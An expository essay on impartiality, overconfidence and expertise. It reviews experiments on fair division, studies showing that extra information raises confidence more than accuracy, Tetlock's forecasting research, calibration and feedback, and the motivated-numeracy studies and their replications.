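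Spectators favoured the stakeholder in their own position. Among the proposals that did not leave everyone equal, spectators in the low position gave the low stakeholder about 20 units more than observers did. Spectators in the medium position gave the medium stakeholder 18 units more, and those in the high position gave the high stakeholder 7 more. A hundred units were worth €10, so the largest difference was about €2, and the spectators gained nothing from it. The evidence is strongest for the low position, since the other two effects were not statistically significant at the 5% level once the researchers adjusted for differences between rounds.

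This is a failure of impartiality whatever the fairest division was, because judges treated the same stakeholder differently depending on their own position. Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2013) call the favouritism surprising in the published version, *Whose Impartiality?*. They also give the outsiders more modest names, changing the working paper's "ideal observers" and "impartial spectators" to "detached observers" and "involved spectators".

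The two groups differed in more than what they knew. The observers had no position to know about, whereas the spectators knew their position and had also experienced getting more or less than others for no good reason. The researchers gave them this experience on purpose, to encourage the sympathy that Smith described. As a result, we can't tell whether the spectators were swayed by knowing their position or by having experienced it. Including spectators who had a position but did not know which it was would have helped to separate the two.

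### When more facts bring people together

In *The Moral High Ground*, the economist James Konow (2008) found that more information made people less biased. He gave 1,383 students at an American university up to six written problems each. In one, the environmental regulator has to decide how far a pulp mill should cut the waste it puts into a river. Some students read that the mill was in another part of the country. Others had to imagine living near it or commuting to a job there. Konow asked all of them what should be done, not what would suit them, and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100.

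He also varied the facts students received. All of them got a basic description, and some also learned how different cuts in waste would affect residents and workers. In Konow's (2006) wording of the same problem in *Is Fairness in the Eye of the Beholder?*, a 60% cut would make the river safe for drinking and swimming but eliminate 20 jobs. Stopping the waste altogether would bring back one more kind of fish but close the mill, eliminating all 400 jobs. Other students instead learned that the labour union and the local homeowners' association took opposite sides, which Konow classed as irrelevant. Another group got both kinds of fact.

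When Konow gave students only the basic description, the two sides' answers were about 14 points apart on average across the six problems. Adding the relevant facts reduced the gap to less than 3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The gap was about 8 points when students got only the irrelevant facts with the description, and also about 8 points when they got both kinds. The irrelevant facts therefore narrowed the gap when added to the description alone, but widened it when students also had the relevant facts.

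Relevant facts brought the opinions of students with no stake closer together. Konow estimates that the standard deviation of their answers, which measures how far answers typically lay from the average, fell from about 26 points to 19. Irrelevant facts alone did not change this spread.

Konow counted a fact as relevant if it clearly shifted the average answer of bystanders with no stake, and as irrelevant if it made no detectable difference once they had the relevant facts. He rewrote some passages until they met these criteria. The method is practical, but a prejudice that the bystanders shared could make a fact count as relevant, as with the tests of relevance for an ideal observer.

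Agreement can also come from a hint in the text. Konow's problem about state support for a student, for example, tells some readers that basic needs cost $800 a month, and many may have just written down $800. Konow (2006) recognised this risk. He pointed out that the pulp mill passage mentions several numbers, and he included a problem about a media merger in which the extra passage suggests no particular figure. He reports that extra information brought opinions closer together across the study. But people can agree on a wrong answer, and these problems have no independent answer to check against.

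### Facts about the case and facts about oneself

The two sets of results are compatible because the studies added different kinds of information. In the German experiment, spectators and observers saw the same starting sums and had the same 180 units to divide, but a spectator also knew her own position. In Konow's study, the students' roles stayed fixed while he added facts about the river, the jobs and the residents. More knowledge of the case can therefore make a judge fairer even if knowledge of her own position makes her less fair.

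Konow's students also show that knowing one's own position doesn't always sway judgment much. Those who imagined living by the river knew where their interests lay, yet good information about the consequences brought their judgments close to those of students who imagined working at the mill. The German students had far fewer relevant facts. Nobody had worked harder or needed the money more, so a spectator who departed from an equal split had little else to guide her. Favouritism may do the most damage when a judge has few relevant facts, but neither experiment tested this directly. A direct test would give spectators a position of their own and vary how much they knew about the case.

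Bargaining research also supports the distinction between knowing about a dispute and knowing one's own side in it. Konow (2006) describes experiments by Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein in which bargainers had plenty of information about a dispute. They deadlocked more often when told which side they were on, because they then read the information in their own favour.

In real disputes the two kinds of fact can be hard to separate. A judge who once lived under a leaking roof knows what damp does to a home, but that experience may also lead her to side with homeowners. Rawls would discard the experience along with the bias. Smith would let her use it, provided she has nothing to gain now. Smith's advice looks better for a single dispute, because a judge must know something about a roof to rule on it. Rawls designed his veil for choosing the principles of a whole society, which doesn't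 require such details.

### What small sums can show

Experiments in which people divide money can show that a change in the judge's situation changes her verdict, and even that an arbitrary label can produce favouritism in someone who has nothing to gain. They can't establish which division is just. Aguiar and colleagues assumed that unearned starting sums should be evened out. Many people would agree, but this is a moral premise, not a finding. Konow (2006) argues that people in experiments with little context often split money equally by default, because they know nothing about anyone's work or needs. If he is right, the observers' equal divisions may reveal little about what they would think fair in a real dispute over wages.

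Detached judges do not always favour equality. Aguiar and colleagues describe an experiment by Stefan Traub and others in which outside umpires objected much less to unequal incomes than people who imagined receiving one of those incomes.

None of these studies measured whether the judges' confidence matched their accuracy, so they bear only on impartiality. The size of the bias also depends on what people stand to lose. In *Blind Spots*, Konow (2005) re-examined earlier experiments, including one in which students divided money between themselves and a stranger. Students kept 62% of an imaginary $5 on average, but 78% when the $5 was real. Raising the real sum to $10 made no clear difference, but we can infer little from that about sums as large as a year's pay. Konow's pulp mill problem involved only imaginary jobs and homes, so it may understate how biased real workers and residents would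 be.

Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests experience does not remove the bias. Konow (2005) describes a survey in which Babcock and her colleagues asked the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable to their own for setting pay. The unions picked districts with higher salaries than the boards did. Teachers were much more likely to have gone on strike where the two sides' figures were further apart.

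## Clinicians, racing handicappers and political forecasters given more to know

A division of money has no right answer, so the experiments on fair shares could not measure accuracy or calibration. Psychologists can measure both when they ask about a patient whose history is on file or a horse race that has already finished. Several have used such tasks to test how extra information about a case affects a judge. Others have followed people with years of general expertise and compared their predictions with what happened.

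### One patient in four instalments

Stuart Oskamp published one of the earliest of these experiments in 1965. As Plous recounts in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Oskamp asked 32 people to read the case of "Joseph Kidd", a 29-year-old man who had been through "adolescent maladjustment". Eight were clinical psychologists, 18 were graduate students in psychology and six were undergraduates.

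Oskamp divided the file into four parts, and the readers answered the same 25 questions after each one. He based the questions on facts about Kidd's life, but readers had to infer the answers from their general impression of his personality. Each question had five options, so a guesser would get 20% right. Readers also rated their confidence in each answer, from 20% for a guess to 100% for certainty.

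| Part of the file just read | Answers right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kidd's present job and war service, in outline | 26% | 33% |
| Childhood to age 12 | 23% | 39% |
| High school and college | 28% | 46% |
| Army service and later life | 28% | 53% |

The readers' accuracy stayed close to chance while their confidence rose by 20 percentage points. By the end, more than nine in ten were overconfident. If they had given every answer the average confidence, their Brier score would have worsened from about 0.20 to about 0.26, almost entirely because of miscalibration.

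Oskamp found no significant difference among the psychologists, graduate students and undergraduates, so he pooled their results. But with only eight psychologists, he could easily have missed a modest advantage for training. He also used only one patient, Kidd. If Kidd was an unusual man whose life did not fit his personality, all 32 readers would have gone wrong, and a second patient might have given a different result.

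### Eight handicappers and forty races

Paul Slovic studied racing handicappers, who had more practice at finding out whether their judgments were right. They predict winners from horses' past records and learn the result the same afternoon. Slovic discussed the experiment in a talk to investment researchers, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (1973).

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, described the experiment for his colleagues in the CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999). Eight experienced handicappers looked through a list of 88 variables, such as the weight a horse had to carry, the jockey's record and the number of days since the last race. Each man picked the 5 variables he would most want to know, then the 10, 20 and 40. The experimenters gave him those items for 40 past races, with anything that would identify the horses removed. At each of the four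 levels of information, he ranked the top five horses in every race and said how confident he was.

Collins reports in *Additional information* that handicappers given five items picked the winner 17% of the time and expected to do so 19% of the time. They were almost perfectly calibrated, and they beat chance, since each race had ten horses. Their accuracy stayed at 17% with ten items and with 40, but their confidence rose to 24% and then to above 30%.

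The handicappers' average accuracy stayed flat, but their individual results varied. Big Al (2020), a contributor to a traders' website, reprinted Slovic's passage on these results in *Study of Horse Handicappers*. All eight handicappers became more confident as they got more information, but only two became more accurate. Three stayed about as accurate as before, and three became less accurate.

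Slovic also had the handicappers judge races a second time, and they often changed their rankings, more so when they had more information. This inconsistency is a separate drawback of knowing more. A judge who would rule for the homeowner on Tuesday and for the builder on Thursday, from the same papers, treats the parties unequally even if she has no preference between them.

Slovic told his audience that the work was still in progress, and Heuer later cited it as an unpublished manuscript. Eight people are too few to say much about handicappers in general. Since each man received his favourite five variables first, the later ones were those he valued less. The experiment therefore shows only that the less useful information raised a handicapper's confidence as though it were useful, not that information is useless to him.

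### Football statistics and basketball names

Later researchers repeated the test on larger numbers of predictions about team sports. In *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (2008), Tsai, Klayman and Hastie reported three studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy as judges received more information. The psychologist Art Markman described one of them in *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), on The Health Care Blog. People who knew college football well predicted the winners of games between two unnamed teams from statistics such as average yards gained. They began with six statistics for each team and received six more at a time until they had 30.

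With 30 measures instead of six, their accuracy rose from about 63% to 67% and their confidence from 68% to 79%. The extra statistics may have helped a little, since a four-point gain in accuracy would matter to anyone betting all season, though Markman treats it as no real change. But confidence rose more than accuracy, so the gap between them grew from five points to 12.

In all three experiments, the same people answered again each time they received more information, so they may have thought they were supposed to feel surer. *The illusion of knowledge* (Hall, Ariss and Todorov, 2007) reduces this problem by comparing two groups. All the participants predicted professional basketball games from each team's win record and the half-time score, but only half were also told the teams' names.

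Basketball fans who knew the names were more confident and believed the names improved their predictions. But knowing the names made participants less accurate because they relied less on the statistics. In another experiment, with real bets, fans who knew the names earned less money and still believed the names had helped them.

Accuracy fell partly because participants backed familiar teams even when the statistics favoured the opponent. This makes the experiment relevant to impartiality as well as accuracy. A court that learns the builder's name may likewise find him easier to believe because he is well known in town.

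### How a fact can add confidence without adding accuracy

If pieces of evidence are independent, a judge who has more of them should be more confident. Suppose the judge in the roof dispute starts with no idea whether the builder caused the leak. A surveyor's report raises the odds that he did to 2 to 1, so the judge should be about 67% sure. An insurer's letter doubles the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%, and a neighbour's statement doubles them again to 8 to 1, or 89%.

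If the insurer had read only the surveyor's report, and the neighbour only the insurer's letter, the second and third documents would add nothing, and the judge should still be 67% sure. If she treated all three as independent evidence, she would be 89% sure. Her verdict, and therefore her accuracy, would be the same as before, but she would be overconfident by 22 points. Much of a racehorse's record overlaps in this way, because a fast horse will have won more races, earned more prize money and attracted better jockeys.

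Tsai and colleagues suggest a second reason, which is that judges don't allow for the limits on their own ability to use information. Even when the thirtieth statistic contains something new, a person can't hold it in mind with the other 29 and weigh each one properly, but he still feels more confident for having read it.

In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes (1979) argued that people are good at choosing which facts matter but poor at combining them. A formula that adds up the facts an expert has chosen often predicts better than the expert, even when its weights are crude.

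Experts also misjudge how many facts they use. Heuer describes a study in which stock market analysts predicted the growth of 50 shares and then explained how much weight they had given to each kind of data. Statistical models fitted to the analysts' predictions described their reasoning more accurately than their own explanations did. In such studies, experts overestimated the importance of minor factors and underestimated how much they relied on a few major ones. An analyst who thinks he has weighed 12 factors, but has weighed only three, will overestimate the support for his conclusion.

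Overlap alone would leave accuracy unchanged, so it doesn't fully explain the basketball experiment, where the added fact displaced more useful ones. Something similar can happen when people reason more without getting new information. In *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, people who first thought about the details of a game gave less weight to the information that best predicted the winner. Tests ruled out fatigue and inattention as explanations. People probably used the details because they were fresh in memory, even though they were nearly worthless for predicting the winner.

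Extra information also gives a judge more freedom to choose which evidence to use. Markman points out that different statistics about a team can support different conclusions, so a person with 30 of them can find plenty that support the one he already prefers. Heuer thought that intelligence analysts usually form a picture first and then select pieces of information to fit it. Agencies liked to compare analysis with a mosaic, in which analysts collect small pieces until a picture appears.

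Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested whether people become better calibrated when they search for evidence against their own view. They asked people to write down reasons before stating their confidence in an answer. Calibration improved when people wrote reasons against the answer but not when they wrote reasons for it, which suggests that they had already thought of the favourable reasons and neglected the others.

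### Tasks that leave little room to improve

In several of these experiments, accuracy may have stayed flat because the added information could not have improved it much. A horse can stumble, and no list of variables will predict that. Kidd's file may not have contained enough to answer Oskamp's questions, in which case even a perfect reader would have scored little better at the end than at the beginning. These results are good evidence that weak information raises confidence, but they give little reason to think that strong information fails to raise accuracy.

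Difficult tasks also tend to make people overconfident, regardless of how much information they have. Plous reports that Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found overconfidence to be greatest when people do little better than chance. It shrinks as accuracy rises towards 80%, and above that people often become underconfident. This helps explain why Oskamp's readers were overconfident, but not why their overconfidence grew with each part of the file, since the task remained equally hard.

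People who seek more information can do better when that information predicts the outcome. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* tested people who varied in their willingness to consider evidence against their own views. The more open-minded participants collected more information before making an estimate, and their estimates were better as a result. They chose what to look for and when to stop, whereas the handicappers had to take another 20 variables whether they needed them or not.

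The CIA chapter separates the two situations by whether analysts have agreed rules for using the data. When they assess whether a military division is ready for combat, they have rules for what to count and how to count it, so their accuracy depends mainly on having complete and correct data. They have no such rules for foreseeing a government's next move and must rely on their own idea of how that government works. More reports won't correct a wrong idea, and analysts may read them as confirming it. Heuer adds that contradictory information can lower an analyst's confidence, so more information doesn't always raise it.

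In medical diagnosis, choosing which facts to collect can matter more than collecting many. In research by Arthur Elstein and others that Heuer cites, medical students who said they aimed to collect information thoroughly made less accurate diagnoses than average. Students who formed a hypothesis early had a reason to look for some facts and ignore others. The comparison does not prove that thoroughness caused the errors, because weaker students may collect everything when they don't know what to look for.

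Whether a customer paid an invoice is a question like how many tanks an army has, and another bank statement may well settle it. Deciding which parent a child should live with is more like predicting a government's behaviour. A judge can read many pages about both parents and still have no agreed rule for reaching a verdict from them.

### Tetlock's twenty years of political forecasts

General expertise ought to help with this problem, because an expert should know which facts matter. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this in politics and economics for about 20 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or giving advice on political and economic trends. They averaged more than 12 years of experience.

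Cato Unbound reports that the study collected about 28,000 predictions, while David Epstein's magazine article *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports 82,361 probability estimates. A typical question had three possible answers, such as whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same, and the expert gave a probability for each. Both totals can therefore be right, since a third of 82,361 is about 27,500.

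The experts' overconfidence was clearest in their surest forecasts. Epstein reports that nearly 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and that more than a quarter of those they called certain did not. Such forecasts gave clients no reason to prepare for the alternative, as a forecast that something "may well happen" would have done.

Epstein calls most of the experts "horrific forecasters" and says that neither their specialty nor their years of experience made any difference. Tetlock describes the results less harshly. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), he, Karvetski and colleagues complain that reviewers often exaggerated the experts' failure. The earlier study showed that experts struggled to beat specialists from other fields who forecast outside their own subjects, but not that they were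 no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

The experts also had trouble beating a simple rule: predict that things will happen as often as they usually do. If a country's leader has lost office in one year out of five, the rule gives a 20% chance for next year, whoever the leader is. The experts could rarely improve on it for changes of leader, changes of policy or economic indicators. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, stresses that although simple algorithms and more complex models outperformed the experts, other people did worse, including Berkeley undergraduates who had only short briefings to go on.

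Knowing something about politics therefore helped, but a well-informed newspaper reader seems to have been able to get most of the benefit. Tetlock could detect little added accuracy from the further years that made someone a specialist on one region.

### Hedgehogs in their own field

The experts differed a good deal from one another, and how they thought mattered more than what they had studied. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between "hedgehogs" and "foxes". According to the Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary of one of Tetlock's talks, hedgehogs have one grand theory, such as Marxism or libertarianism, which they extend confidently into many subjects, while foxes distrust grand theories, forecast more hesitantly and change their minds when events go against them.

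Foxes were more accurate and better calibrated than hedgehogs. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts, where they were worse than people who merely followed the news. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* reports that they did particularly poorly on these forecasts within their own specialty, and that they got worse as they gained experience and credentials. Knowing more made it easier for them to fit any event into their theory.

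This is the clearest case so far of general expertise making judgment worse. It resembles the football results, since a hedgehog with 30 years of reading has even more facts to choose from than a fan with 30 statistics. But Tetlock sorted the experts by their answers to a questionnaire about how they thought, so hedgehogs may have differed from foxes in other ways. For instance, television and newspapers prefer confident guests with a simple story, which may encourage hedgehogs to make forecasts bolder than their private beliefs.

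Specialists' forecasts are not always poor, even over long periods. Tetlock and colleagues revisited some questions he had asked in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. They counted someone as an expert on a topic if that person had postgraduate training in it and saw it as central to their professional identity. Experts on nuclear weapons were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire them. Experts on borders and secession had no such advantage in predicting which borders would change.

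The researchers also checked how much the nuclear experts' success depended on luck. The experts' advantage grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, but disappeared when they rescored them as if a nuclear war had broken out. The samples were small, and the forecasters had answered hurriedly on a flawed probability scale. Still, the results make it hard to maintain that political expertise is useless in general. Its value seems to depend on the question, and a specialist can't tell whether her expertise will help from how well she feels she knows the subject.

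### Forecasters who know how often they are right

Weather forecasters offer the best-known contrast. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported in 1984 that forecasters' stated chances of rain or snow matched how often it fell almost perfectly. Plous compares their results with a 1981 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead, which found that doctors were badly overconfident when they estimated the chance that a patient had pneumonia.

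Both groups had long training, so training can't explain the difference. Plous notes that expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers, like weather forecasters, show little or no overconfidence, and that all three groups get regular feedback on their judgments. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but a doctor who treats a cough as pneumonia may never learn what it was, because the patient gets better either way.

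The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, though. A doctor who misses pneumonia may lose a patient, while one who wrongly suspects it may only order an unnecessary X-ray. Doctors therefore have a reason to estimate the chance as high, out of caution as well as belief. Weather forecasters also make the same kind of prediction every day, with much better theories and measurements than anyone has for politics.

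Tetlock later helped to show that ordinary political forecasts can improve too. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency serving the American intelligence services, ran a tournament for five teams and a control group. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, participants gave probabilities for hundreds of world events, most of them between a month and a year away. One question asked whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The organisers chose questions whose sensible answers lay between 10% and 90%, and scored every forecast with Brier's original formula.

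The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. Its organisers assigned volunteers to different conditions so they could compare methods directly. A training course of under an hour taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to watch for common biases, and it improved scores by roughly a tenth. People who worked in teams also did better than people who worked alone. The organisers then grouped the most accurate forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into their own teams, and these teams did best.

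In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said the tournament put his earlier results in a new light because it suggested that organisers can spot and cultivate forecasting talent. The volunteers had learned how to use what they knew and how much to trust it, without becoming experts on the South China Sea. Their success on questions that resolved within a year doesn't show that they could forecast events 25 years ahead.

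### Whether feedback decides if expertise is calibrated

The weather forecasters and the tournament both support the idea that experts become well calibrated when they get prompt, clear feedback, as does the poor record of people who don't get it. Heuer writes that intelligence analysts receive little systematic feedback and seldom know whether an event they predicted happened for the reasons they gave. Long-range forecasters get even worse feedback. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that many old forecasts are too vague to check. Someone who made a precise 25-year forecast in 1997 had to wait until 2022 to learn the result.

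But Slovic's handicappers are an awkward case, because few professions get faster or clearer feedback, and yet 40 variables made them badly overconfident. Perhaps they learned from the races how confident to be only when they worked in their normal way. They were well calibrated with five variables, which may be about as many as a handicapper uses at the track. Another possibility is that handicappers learn whether their horse won but keep no record of how sure they were, whereas a weather forecaster publishes a probability every day and can later count how often it rained when she said 30%.

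Feedback also helps little when nothing in the evidence predicts the answer. In *A Little Learning*, Fischhoff and Slovic (1978) gave students a few examples of a task to study before testing them on new ones. In the first experiment, students had five minutes to study ten handwritten copies of a Latin sentence, half by Americans and half by Europeans. Only one group's copies were labeled with the correct answer. Both groups then judged ten new samples and stated their confidence, from 50% to 100%.

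Fischhoff and Slovic thought they had picked an impossible task, and predicted that the labels would make students more confident but no more accurate. To their surprise, the labels increased both confidence and accuracy. They were surprised by the same result when students sorted invented descriptions of stomach ulcers into malignant and benign. Fischhoff and Slovic then tried harder tasks, including predicting from price charts whether shares would rise or fall.

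| Task | Right, after labelled examples | Confidence | Right, after unlabelled examples | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 77% | 75% | 53% | 65% |
| Ulcers | 76% | 70% | 59% | 60% |
| Share prices | 49% | 64% | 44% | 67% |
| Horse races | 42% | 60% | 39% | 65% |
| Children's drawings | 54% | 67% | 52% | 68% |

On the first two tasks, students who saw the labels learned from them and knew roughly how much they had learned. On the other three, the labels barely improved accuracy, and students were overconfident whether or not they had seen them. The labels did not raise students' confidence, which the researchers had feared they would. Even when the researchers told a new group that judging the drawings was nearly impossible, average confidence fell only to about 63%.

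Fischhoff and Slovic distinguished studying solved examples from getting feedback. The ideal, in their view, is a concentrated series of cases in which a person judges first and then learns the right answer, perhaps with an explanation of what went wrong. A student who sees the answer beside the example never commits to her own, so she can easily believe she would have got it right. Most working judges get even less than this. When a higher court overturns a ruling about the leaking roof, the judge learns from it that other judges disagreed, but not what made the roof leak.

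In the tournament, the volunteers who had taken the course did better than those who hadn't, even though the scoring gave both groups feedback, so something other than feedback must explain the difference. Feedback probably helps most when people state their confidence as a number, someone keeps a record, and there is something to learn from the evidence. Training and colleagues can then help further.

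Feedback may also fail when the judge wants a particular answer. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, asked fans of American football to predict games each week of the 2008 season. The fans could earn money for accuracy, and they learned the results within days. After four months of results, they were still as over-optimistic about their favourite teams as they had been at the start of the season.

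## Numerate citizens and trained philosophers facing contested questions

People with political loyalties can badly want a study to come out one way. Skill in reasoning seems like the obvious remedy. Someone good with numbers should be harder to mislead about crime figures, and someone who has spent a career on ethics should have steadier moral judgments than most people. Researchers have tested both ideas, the first on thousands of ordinary citizens and the second on several hundred professional philosophers.

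### The same table about a skin cream and a gun ban

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a short problem about the results of an invented study. About half read about a new cream for skin rashes, and the others read about cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns in public. The four numbers were the same for both topics. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, reused the problem and listed the numbers. The table below shows them for one version of the gun problem. Participants did not see the last column and had to work it out.

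| | Cities where crime rose | Cities where crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on concealed handguns | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| No ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants had to say whether cities with a ban were more likely to see crime rise or fall than cities without one. The right method is to compare the shares. Crime rose in 75% of the cities with a ban and in 84% of the others, so cities with a ban did better. Two simpler comparisons wrongly make the ban look bad. One is that crime rose in 223 of the cities with a ban and fell in only 75, which ignores the cities without a ban. The other is that crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and only 107 without one, which ignores that more than twice as many cities had a ban.

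Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. For some participants they swapped the column headings, so the table showed that cities with a ban did worse. They did the same with the cream. Each person saw only one version, so the researchers could compare how people with similar politics read the same numbers under different headings.

Overall, 59% of participants got the problem wrong, more than the 50% expected from guessing. They also took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and willingness to reason with numbers, and got 3.7 questions right on average. Among roughly the top tenth, who got at least seven right, 75% solved the skin cream problem but only 57% solved the gun problem.

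### Poor understanding or loyalty to a group

The researchers wanted to know why Americans disagree about facts that scientists can investigate, such as whether the climate is warming. One possible explanation, which they call the science comprehension thesis, is that many people understand evidence poorly and rely on quick impressions. If so, political disagreement over the gun table should shrink as numeracy rises.

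Kahan and colleagues favoured a different account, the identity-protective cognition thesis. One citizen's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on crime, but she can lose her friends' trust if she holds the wrong one. It therefore makes sense for her, though not for the country, to interpret evidence in a way that keeps her in agreement with her group. A numerate person has the same incentive and is better able to act on it, so disagreement should grow with numeracy.

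In this experiment, the gap between people whose side the data favoured and people whose side it contradicted did grow with numeracy. The researchers used a statistical model to compare the two groups. Among people with three right answers on the numeracy test, the first group was 25 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly. Among those with seven, the gap was 45 points. The estimated increase of 20 points was rough, with a margin of error of 16 points either way. On the skin cream problem, liberals and conservatives did about equally well at both levels of numeracy.

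The gap widened because numeracy helped people mainly when the right answer was welcome. When the table showed that crime rose with the ban, highly numerate conservatives were 21 points more likely to see this than less numerate ones. When it showed that crime fell, highly numerate liberals were 32 points more likely to see it than less numerate ones. When the right answer was unwelcome, the advantage was only 3 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals, too small to distinguish from chance. Highly numerate partisans were therefore more accurate on average than less numerate ones, but less impartial.

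Kahan and colleagues think most people stop at the quick answer if they like it and look harder if they don't, but that only numerate people then find the mistake. Even when the right answer suited them, less numerate partisans did much worse than numerate ones. The researchers therefore rule out the simpler idea that people ignored the table and gave their party's answer, because both groups would then have done equally well in those cases.

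The two accounts imply different remedies. If poor understanding causes the conflict, better schooling should help, or governments could leave technical decisions to experts. If loyalty causes it, these measures leave the motive in place, and it matters more to stop factual questions from becoming signs of group membership. Kahan and colleagues point out that this happens to few questions. Americans do not split by party over whether antibiotics work, for example.

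### Attempts to repeat the result

The finding became famous, partly because it suggested that clever people are the most biased. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, were among those who reported failing to replicate it. They gave 76 Brown University students nine problems each, some about contested policies and some about neutral topics such as fertilizer. The students did better when the data supported their views, but the numerate ones were no more biased than the rest.

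Kahan objected to that description because the new study differed so much from his own. Only 1% of the students called themselves conservative, and the main analysis covered 55 people. Ballarini and Sloman had warned that their sample might be too small to detect the effect. The psychologist Mark Brandt (2017) sided with Kahan in *Key Insight*, a post on the website of Kahan's research project. He added that students at one university may not include enough people who are bad with numbers, and that answering several problems in a row differs from answering one. He concluded that the study reveals "not much" about motivated numeracy.

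Kahan's objection was fair, but it does not apply to the larger studies that followed. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) publicly committed to an analysis plan before testing about 3,000 people. According to Yu and Opfer, the replication found no general tendency for political bias to increase with numeracy.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) designed the test in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* to meet Kahan's requirements. They recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, and one of the original researchers confirmed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. They used the original numbers and divided the participants among five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation. Every participant faced a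 political problem, compared with about half of the original 1,111.

People were 9 points more likely to read the table correctly when the result suited their politics. More numerate people were also more accurate, but by almost exactly the same amount whether the result suited their politics or not, so the political gap neither grew nor shrank with numeracy. On gun control, the original topic, the gap was smaller among more numerate people, at 2 points in the upper half for numeracy and 19 points in the lower half. But fewer than 500 people were tested on that topic, so a difference that large could have arisen by chance.

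Stagnaro and colleagues count one independent team, in Australia, that found the original pattern, six that did not, and three with mixed results, including Persson and colleagues. One of the mixed cases suggests that the topic matters. Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, showed about 1,200 Swedes tables on refugees and crime and on gender quotas and company profits. Participants were biased on both topics, but the more numerate were less biased than others about refugees and more biased about quotas.

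Politically motivated reasoning doesn't appear on every divisive topic. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found no meaningful difference in how Democrats and Republicans read tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

Together, these studies make it unlikely that numeracy generally makes people more partisan. It may do so on some topics, and the first experiment may have tested one of them, or its result may have been partly luck. The more dependable finding is that people read a table more accurately when they like the result. This effect is often about as strong in numerate people as in everyone else.

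### Bias, or a reasonable use of earlier beliefs

Even where numerate people do lean towards welcome results, loyalty may not be the reason. Suppose a woman is 90% sure, on good grounds, that gun bans reduce crime, which is odds of 9 to 1. She then reads a study whose results would be three times as likely if bans increased crime as if they reduced it. If she weighs the study properly, her odds drop to 3 to 1, and she is still 75% sure that bans reduce crime.

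She would still be wrong to say that the study itself showed a fall in crime. Kahan and colleagues asked what the data showed, but some participants may instead have said what they believed after seeing the data. Those participants would have misunderstood the question rather than deceived themselves.

People also use their earlier beliefs to decide when to check their work. If the judge in the roof dispute adds up the builder's invoice and gets £400,000 for a few dozen tiles, she will add it up again, but if a slip gives her £4,000 instead of £3,000, she may not notice. A judge who is good at arithmetic will then correct her surprising mistakes and leave the plausible ones, even if she doesn't want any particular total. Checking this way would produce the pattern Kahan and colleagues found, since numerate people would find the right answer mostly when the quick one surprised them.

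One of the original results fits this explanation. Whatever their politics, participants did an estimated 26 points better when the right answer was that crime rose with the ban. The researchers had not predicted this. They suggest that many people across the political spectrum expected a ban not to work. If so, the quick, wrong answer in that version, that the ban had reduced crime, would have seemed odd to them and worth checking.

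The first experiment could not separate political loyalty from prior belief, because the researchers sorted people by party and ideology, not by what they already thought about gun bans. Among Yu and Opfer's 1,000 online participants, political outlook was only weakly related to beliefs about gun control. Yu and Opfer found no sign that numeracy increased bias when they sorted people by politics. They did find signs of this when they sorted people by prior beliefs, not only for gun control but also for the skin cream, on which no political party has a position.

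That points to belief rather than loyalty, but Yu and Opfer had not planned this analysis. Stagnaro and colleagues, with more than twice as many participants, also asked people for their views in advance and found no such pattern. In their data, agreement with a person's politics raised accuracy by about 8 points, and agreement with her earlier beliefs raised it by another 6. Numeracy didn't noticeably change either figure. Both belief and loyalty therefore seem to matter, though it is hard to measure beliefs precisely enough to be sure that the remaining effect of politics is loyalty.

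A better design would create the beliefs and the loyalties separately. Researchers could invent a policy, then randomly assign participants to read background evidence for or against it and, independently, to be told that their own party supports or opposes it. Everyone would then read the same table and say what it shows and whether the policy works. If only the background evidence changed how people read the table, earlier beliefs would be responsible. If the party's position changed how people with the same evidence read it, loyalty would be the likelier cause.

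Even with this design, answers to the second question would be ambiguous, because a person who trusts her party could reasonably treat its support as evidence that a policy works. Her party's opinion would not justify a different answer to the first question, which depends only on the proportions in a table.

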